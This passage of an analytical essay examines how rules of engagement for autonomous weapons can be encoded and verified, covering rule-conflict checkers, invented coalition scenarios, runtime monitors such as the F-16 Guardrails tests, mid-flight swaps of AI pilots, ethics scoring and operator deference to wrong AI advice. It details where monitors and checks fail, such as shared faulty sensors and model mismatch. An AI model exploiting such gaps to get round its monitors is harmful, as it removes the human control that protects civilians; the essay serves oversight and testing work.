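The last row is the most informative because the people who wrote those rules had already reviewed them by hand. They had missed 20 conflicts, all of which occur only in particular situations. They co-wrote the article but worked separately from the people who built the tool. The tool took less than a minute per system and raised six false alarms, all about gaps. Feng and colleagues give a total of 62 real problems, but their detailed results add up to 68.

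More than half of the problems were gaps, but the tool finds a gap only if someone has first listed the harmful behaviour that the rules should prevent. It therefore misses gaps that allow harmful behaviour nobody has thought of.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a sensible rule can fail. A care robot must call for help within four minutes if its user is on the floor, unless the user does not agree. An unconscious user cannot agree, so the robot never calls. Applying the exception only if the user is responsive fixes the rule, but requires the robot to be able to tell whether the user is responsive.

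The same rule also clashed with an order to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling against the user's wishes to one minute. That removes the clash they describe, but the robot then has to respect a refusal for only a minute. And if the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the smoke alarm, the ban runs past the two-minute deadline, so the rules still clash unless the robot has already called. A checker can identify a clash, but the people responsible for the rule have to decide whether the repaired version still matches their intent.

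Some features of the York system would cause trouble with ROE. Its language has no word for "may", only rules that require an action or ban it for a limited time, so an engineer who encoded "may engage" as a response would turn a permission into a duty. The language also does not allow a ban without a time limit, because that would disable the action permanently. The ban on attacking people who surrender has no time limit, so engineers would have to keep renewing it.

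The third problem is scale. Two rules need checking against each other only if they concern some of the same events, which was true of 49 of the 210 possible pairs in the largest York test. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect most sets of rules to be like this, with tens of rules and limited overlap. But ROE are largely about one action, opening fire, so if three allies contributed 40 rules each, a large share of the 7,140 possible pairs might need checking. Even with 49 pairs, the search for redundant rules failed to finish within six hours when the deadlines were eight times longer.

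### Two orders that clash for 90 seconds

The same reasoning applies to the vessels that Arvia and Belmark sent to escort merchant ships. Arvia orders a vessel to fire within 30 seconds if the ship it is escorting is attacked. Belmark orders it to hold fire for two minutes after warning a boat, so the crew has time to turn away.

```
A1   when EscortAttacked     then OpenFire       within 30 seconds
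B1   when WarningBroadcast   then not OpenFire   within 2 minutes
```

Each order makes sense by itself. The checker would look for a sequence like this one:

| Time | Event | Arvia's order | Belmark's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The vessel warns a boat | Does not apply | No firing until 120 seconds |
| 20 seconds | The boat attacks the merchant ship | Fire by 50 seconds | No firing |
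| 50 seconds | Arvia's deadline arrives | Must fire | Must not fire |

The orders clash whenever the attack begins less than 90 seconds after the warning. They also clash if the vessel broadcasts a warning after the attack has begun but before firing.

The checker would still report the clash if "unless escortUnderAttack" were added to Belmark's order, although this is the obvious repair and an officer reading the new line would probably approve it. The language checks an exception only once, when the event that triggers the rule occurs. At 0 seconds nobody is attacking, so the ban starts and lasts two minutes whatever the boat does next.

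The officer took "unless" to cover the whole two minutes, but in the code it covers only the first instant. To encode what the officer meant, engineers would have to make the vessel repeat the check throughout the two minutes, for example with a one-second ban that a clock renews until an attack begins.

The checker treats "EscortAttacked" as one event, so it would not detect if Arvia and Belmark defined an attack differently. The opposite mistake, giving one thing two names, is easier to find. In the dressing robot tests, the conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability.

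### Scenarios judged by lawyers from several nations

Witt and colleagues recommend testing encoded law against decided court cases, but few such cases deal with ROE. A coalition could instead write its own short cases, ask lawyers and operators from each nation what the rules require in each one, and compare their answers with the code's output. The lawyers wouldn't need to read code to take part. Nobody appears to have published such a test using real ROE.

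Accident inquiries could supply some of the cases, such as a friendly aircraft that descends towards a battery without answering the battery's identification query. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the American research organisation CNA, could help with others. It lists 565 questions about the risks of military autonomy, collected from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Each question could prompt a scenario. Engineers can also turn each one into a testable requirement, and commanders can use the list before an operation.

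Scenarios work best in pairs that differ by a single fact, such as whether a boat has stopped its engine, because if the answer changes, that fact is the reason. Each person should answer alone before discussion, choose between "yes", "no" and "the rules do not settle it", and identify the words in the rule that led to their answer.

In this invented example, five lawyers from each country judge whether a boat has shown hostile intent. The numbers are those who answered "yes".

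| Scenario | Arvia | Belmark | Corland | Total | What to encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew aims a rocket launcher at the merchant ship | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 of 15 | True for all three |
| The boat follows for half an hour and ignores warnings | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 15 | True for Arvia, false for the others |
| The boat turns sharply towards the ship while flying a white flag | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 of 15 | Unsettled, so ask a person |

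The second and third scenarios have the same total, and a majority vote would give "no" in both. But in the second, the countries have clear but different positions, so that vote would impose Belmark's reading on Arvia. In the third, no country has a settled position, so each government should clarify the rule or a person should decide each case.

The coalition should therefore record each answer along with the country that gave it, the reason, and the wording it relied on. Dissent within a country is worth recording too, since a lone dissenter among five lawyers may have noticed something the others missed. An encoding would pass if it matched a country's answer whenever that country's lawyers all agreed, and referred the case to a person whenever they didn't.

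The engineers should not see all the scenarios beforehand, or they may write code that fits only those cases. If an encoding gets 300 scenarios right out of 300, its error rate is probably below 1%, because an encoding that was wrong 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99³⁰⁰). But this holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of what the system will meet, and staffs tend to write the cases they can imagine. If fifteen lawyers each spend five minutes per answer, 300 scenarios would take 375 hours of legal work, which is practical for rules that stay in force for years but not for an order issued that morning.

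### Which errors get through

The methods have different blind spots, so using all three is worth the expense for an armed system.

| Error | Second person encodes the rule | Rule checker | Multinational scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" encoded as "must" | Often caught | Usually missed | Caught if a scenario asks whether the system may hold fire |
| Two rules that clash for a short time | Usually missed | Caught | Caught only if a scenario has the right timing |
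| A missing exception | Caught if the other person included it | Caught if someone listed the danger | Caught if a scenario depends on it |
| One word with different national meanings | Caught only if the two people come from different nations | Missed | Caught if a scenario turns on the difference |
| A misreading that everyone shares | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A false sensor reading | Missed | Missed | Missed |

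Shared misreadings are hard to prevent because the people who write an encoding and those who check it often have the same training. Language models could produce extra encodings with little effort, but models trained on similar texts may make the same mistake. People from another service or country would be more likely to notice the misreading.

None of the three methods catches false readings, because they all assume that the facts they are given are true. The mission proofs similarly assumed that a vehicle could recognise every violation.

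No method can cover situations that nobody imagined. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances", and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient. They also expect that some groups will never agree on the rules. In that case they would cancel the project, which they consider a good outcome because it keeps a system that could violate people's norms out of use. A coalition could often take the less drastic step of having an officer make the disputed decision instead of the machine.

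## Checking that the fielded system obeys as rules change

A weapon can break a rule of engagement even if lawyers have approved every line of the encoding. For example, to obey a ban on firing within 500 metres of a hospital, a drone needs an accurate position, a current map, the right version of the rule and a reliable way to lock the weapon, and its operator has to leave the safeguard switched on. If each of these five conditions holds 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five hold only about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Verification therefore has to cover the whole system, including the people, and someone has to repeat parts of the verification after every change.

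### Proof, simulation, trials and monitors

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system never breaks a stated limit. Simulation tests the software in thousands of artificial cases, and field trials test the real machine in a few real ones. In runtime assurance, independent monitors watch the system as it runs and override it when it nears a set limit.

A series of flight tests in California shows how these methods fit together. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios flown over five flights in September 2024, using a modified F-16 fighter fitted with a monitor called Guardrails. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits that included, in various combinations, a boundary on the map, an altitude floor and ceiling, and a maximum of 4 g.

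The monitor continuously predicts what would happen if it took over and flew a backup manoeuvre, a half-turn at constant altitude. While that manoeuvre would stay well inside every limit, the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes more of the backup into the pilot's commands. In simplified form:

```
h        =  smallest margin to any limit during the backup manoeuvre
λ        =  e^(−β × h)       (λ = 1 when no margin is left)
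command  =  (1 − λ) × pilot's command  +  λ × backup command
```

The engineers choose β, which sets how late and how sharply the monitor steps in. When λ is 0.25, the aircraft follows a blend of three-quarters pilot and one-quarter backup.

The F-16 stayed inside the boundary and the altitude limits in every test. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the monitor relied on a simplified model of how the controls respond. The proof behind Guardrails was sound for the model, and the difference between the model and the aircraft appeared only in flight. But 14 successes out of 14 are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five, so the flights could not replace the proof. No AI pilot flew in these tests, although Singletary and colleagues designed the monitor to supervise one.

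### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Guardrails requires a model of how the aircraft moves, a number that stays positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup that is always acceptable. All three are available for a no-fire zone, where the number is the distance to the edge and the backup is to keep the weapon locked. For a time limit, the number is the seconds remaining.

Two allies' area limits are also easy to combine, because the monitor uses the smaller margin. But the backup has to keep to both limits. A jet flying at 200 metres per second in a 60-degree bank needs about 4.7 kilometres to turn around. If Belmark's and Corland's no-fly zones leave a narrower corridor between them, a jet could fly safely along it, but the half-turn would take it into one of the zones. The engineers would then need a different backup.

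A monitor also depends on accurate readings. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on ground vehicles, lists drifting position estimates, outdated maps and tampering with satellite navigation among the causes of boundary violations. If the monitor gets its position from the same faulty receiver as the autopilot, it will let the vehicle cross the boundary.

Guardrails requires a predictive model, a safety margin and a backup action, and none of these is reliably available for proportionality. No physical model predicts who will be in a building, and the law defines no unit for calculating a margin. Holding fire is usually an acceptable backup, but not when a missile is heading for a frigate. A monitor can enforce a casualty limit that a commander has set for a particular target, as Zając proposes, but then the commander is the one judging proportionality.

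Researchers are extending monitors from checking single limits to checking whole missions. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor checks whether a simulated car with a faulty planner can still reach its required checkpoints within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. The experiment compares the monitor with five alternatives over 108 runs each. This is a step towards monitoring a commander's intent, but checking whether a merchant crew is safe is harder to automate than counting checkpoints.

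### Shield AI's monitors for Hivemind

Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, flies uncrewed aircraft. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes monitors that sit between Hivemind and the flight controls and intervene if a command would endanger the aircraft. Logan is an engineering director at the company, so this is Shield AI's own account.

The 2025 tests used small aircraft. In June, a monitor aboard a Cessna 170 gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened. In November, a test on a light aircraft combined warnings about terrain and other air traffic. Shield AI planned to offer the monitors to customers by mid-2026.

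The Lieber Institute suggests that such monitors could help commanders evaluate whether the expected harm to civilians remains proportionate, but Logan's account gives little support for this. The monitors prevent collisions, which doesn't stop an aircraft from bombing the wrong building. They may help indirectly by making the flight path more predictable, but Logan describes no monitor that checks a target or a rule of engagement.

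### The aircraft that changed software in flight

On 24 February 2026, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril designed to accompany crewed fighters, switched in flight from the Hivemind AI pilot to Anduril's own, Lattice. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of acquiring the aircraft, confirming the switch.

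Claims about how well the software performed come from the companies. Anduril said the switch was seamless and both programs completed the same test points. Shield AI said Hivemind had completed everything required to demonstrate "full integration and mission autonomy" (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*). These statements leave out how hard the test points were and whether any involved deciding not to attack.

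Swapping autonomy software mid-flight is no longer unusual. On 15 April, Northrop Grumman switched between three companies' programs in one flight, as McDonald (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*.

The YFQ-44A could change programs because the Air Force's standard design separates flight software, which keeps the aircraft safely in the air, from mission software, which decides how to carry out a human pilot's directions. One Air Force officer called the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat". The change matters for weapons too, since The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that it came within two days of the aircraft flying with an air-to-air missile.

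### Would the rules of engagement carry over?

The published accounts of the flight do not mention rules of engagement (ROE). Whether encoded rules would survive such a change depends on where the engineers put them.

| Where the encoded rules are | What happens when the mission software changes |
|---|---|
| Inside each mission program | The new program applies its own version, which may differ or be out of date |
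| In a file that both programs read | The wording stays the same, but each program may define the terms differently |
| In a separate gate between the mission software and the weapon | The same code checks both programs' proposals, but may still depend on their classifications |

A separate gate, like Arkin's ethical governor, is the safest of these, but it does not determine whether a predicate such as "hostile" is true. If Hivemind classified a boat as hostile and Lattice classified it as unknown, the gate would permit an attack with Hivemind and block it with Lattice, even though the rules had not changed.

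The new program might also lack a record of what has already happened. Belmark's order forbids fire for two minutes after a warning. If the vessel changes software 60 seconds after the warning and the new program has no record of it, the ban ends a minute early. The expiry time of a human approval or a running total of civilians put at risk could be lost in the same way. A useful test would start the two-minute timer, switch programs halfway through and check that the weapon stays locked for the remaining minute.

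### Readiness levels for legal and ethical compliance

DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme, which tries to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin, describes a method for scoring a weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters after the number can mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately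 reducing civilian harm and B for acting honourably.

To reach a score, the team breaks the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims, until evidence can settle each one. It first rates the mission's difficulty and uses design and test records to rate the weapon's capability. Then it simulates many versions of the mission and scores what the weapon does. The example is the convoy beside the hospital. Arkin and colleagues describe the method but report no scores.

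The legal minimum depends on whose lawyer defines it, which is a weakness for a coalition. A drone that targets an oil depot funding the enemy's war might score 1 with an American lawyer and 0 with a Danish one. It is also unclear what "20% more lawful than the minimum" means.

In *REBAR*, another DARPA-funded team (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar. They divided the five principles into 135 measurable checks and generated 215 versions of the scene. The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, so it would have passed a test of mission success alone. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in scenes that the team rated as easy. The team concludes that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

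The scoring needs care, however. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks it passed. A separate confidence figure records the share of checks passed. Diller and colleagues give this example:

| Check | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Passed | Failed |
| B | 80 | Passed | Passed |
| C | 50 | Passed | Passed |
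| **Score** | | **30** | **50** |
| **Confidence** | | **100%** | **67%** |

The drone's score rose from 30 to 50 because it failed the easiest check. The confidence figure shows the failure, but a commander who compared two drones by score alone could choose the worse one.

The difficulty ratings can also mislead. Each scene gets the rating of its *easiest* condition, so thick fog without rain counts as easy. This prevents a drone from earning a high rating for a success that was hard in only one respect, but some failures in "easy" scenes may have happened in quite difficult conditions.

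### Weapons reviews and rules that change overnight

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to conduct one, and the United States conducts similar reviews as policy. Reviewers assess whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, which requires them to predict how the weapon will behave.

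AI complicates this because its software keeps changing. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Articles of War, 2025) compares acquiring some AI systems to buying a service rather than a product, and warns that contracts and trade secrets may prevent the state reviewing the weapon from seeing the company's test data. *Compliance by Design II* (Articles of War, 2026) adds that frequent remote updates make records harder to keep current, and that jamming may change how the software behaves.

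States publish little about how long weapon reviews take, but gathering test data and legal and technical advice can easily take months. A staff can change ROE in hours, so it is impossible to review the whole weapon after each change, though skipping the check is dangerous.

A state could instead review a range of permitted settings in advance. For example, the review might cover firing zones at sea up to 20 kilometres across and searches of up to an hour. Moving the zone or shortening the search would then need only a quick check, while a rule that allowed attacks on a new type of boat would fall outside the review.

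| Change | What the earlier review may still cover | What to recheck before use |
|---|---|---|
| A new boundary or time limit within the reviewed range | Sensors, classifier and weapon effects | Whether the system loaded the right values, and whether they clash with other rules |
| An existing rule switched on or off | Sensors, classifier and weapon effects | Conflicts between rules, and every scenario that the rule affects |
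| A new type of target | Weapon effects, if the surroundings are similar | The classifier's errors on that target, and the legality of the new use |
| A new classifier or mission program | The airframe and warhead | Every predicate, threshold and scenario |
| A move from open sea to a crowded port | The rules' basic logic | Maps, civilian numbers, error rates and casualty estimates |
| A partner joining or leaving | Each nation's own system | The combined rules, and whose approval counts |

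Loading a new rule is already easier than checking it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) demonstrates an assistive robot whose rules can change while it runs. On a weapon, most of the time would go into checking what the new rule does in combination with the others.

A software change can alter the effect of a rule that has not changed. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule of engagement that permits an autonomous weapon to act only if its classifier is at least 88% accurate on known test data. Under that rule, the weapon could not act with a new classifier that was 86% accurate, so the operator would need the new figure before the next mission. But if the enemy repainted its vehicles, the recorded figure would stay at 88% while accuracy in the field fell.

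Blycha and colleagues propose registering the exact state of each system's AI model and tying the weapons review to that state. An unreviewed update would then be easy to detect. The register would not show whether the update mattered, so engineers and lawyers would still have to decide which parts of the review to repeat.

### What partners can verify without sharing secrets

Suppose Arvia wants to bring an armed drone into the coalition but will not show Corland its ROE, code or test data. Corland can still check several things.

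Corland could write its own scenarios and keep them sealed until the test. Arvia would run them on the drone's real software while Corland's officers watched, and the system would return only "fire", "hold" or "ask a person". Corland would learn how the drone responded without seeing the code.

Even these answers leak information. If the drone holds fire within a secret distance of a hospital, up to 1,024 metres, ten well-chosen scenarios would reveal that distance to the nearest metre, because each answer can halve the remaining range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Arvia would therefore want to limit the number of scenarios, while Corland would want enough to find rare errors. They could compromise by having a small joint team see the individual answers and report only whether the drone met Corland's conditions.

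Corland also needs to know that the drone on the mission runs the software that passed the test. The drone could publish a hash of its software before take-off, just as allies could publish hashes of their secret logs. Both countries would need to inspect the component that computes the hash, but this would reveal much less than inspecting the whole program.

The strongest protection is for Corland to attach its own software to the missiles or streams of target data it supplies, so that it can block forbidden uses whatever Arvia's code recommends. This software can enforce an area restriction, a time limit or a target list, but not proportionality, because it would need Arvia's evidence about the target and the civilians nearby.

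Partners can also describe how they conduct weapons reviews. Articles of War considers this openness useful for building confidence even when the results are secret, and notes that states have no agreed system for verifying each other's military AI. But a good description of a review is weaker evidence than a test, and neither would show Corland that Arvia's real orders match its declared ones.

Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a decision aid's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard of a reasonable commander. They also warn about depending on companies' "black box" models. Denmark could probably get that information more easily before signing a contract than during a war.

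### How well anyone tests targeting aids

Shoker and Dorsey argue in their 2026 critique, *Testing the Limits*, that AI companies mostly test language models in fixed, controlled settings, which indicate little about how the models perform in a hurried military headquarters. They want the model, its data and interface, the operators, the chain of command and the speed of work to be tested together. A model that gives good answers one at a time may be much less safe when an officer has to assess hundreds of them in a morning.

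The scale of AI-assisted targeting makes these checks urgent. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in its war against Iran, and that the US struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Pentagon has also reported that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey seem right to object that nobody has independently verified this, and that faster checking is not the same as more accurate checking.

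Their evidence on outcomes is weaker. They cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, which shows that the campaign was deadly but not whether AI increased or reduced the toll. Determining that would require a comparison with similar strikes planned without AI. They reply, in effect, that governments should have to prove such systems safe before using them. Governments do hold the data that outsiders lack.

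### Whether operators catch the errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on the aircraft identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

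In the easier rounds, where the cadets could check the answer themselves, they switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

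The 8.3% probably understates the problem because it counts only people who changed their answer. It excludes any cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and then saw it confirmed. If a targeting aid made 1,000 recommendations a day and 5% were wrong, operators who performed like the cadets would switch to about four of the 50 wrong answers each day. They would also miss other errors because they had made the same mistake themselves from the start.

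Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same rate as the public. This figure is hard to interpret because the 516 trials used to calculate it appear to include cadets who already agreed with the advice and had no answer to change. That number is close to the expected total of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, but an officer who opens a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. The experiment did not test the effect of this order. A coalition could do so by showing half its operators the recommendation at the start and the other half only after they had made their own assessment.

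Operators' care may also matter less than the rules they work under. Shoker and Dorsey repeat the disputed report of 20-second approvals in Israel, but Kahn and colleagues think it is probably wrong and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, more careful operators would not have prevented the errors, because the commanders' rules already allowed them.

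The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the source really was tested that way. In a coalition, an officer may see the word "tested" on a partner's recommendation without being allowed to see the tests.
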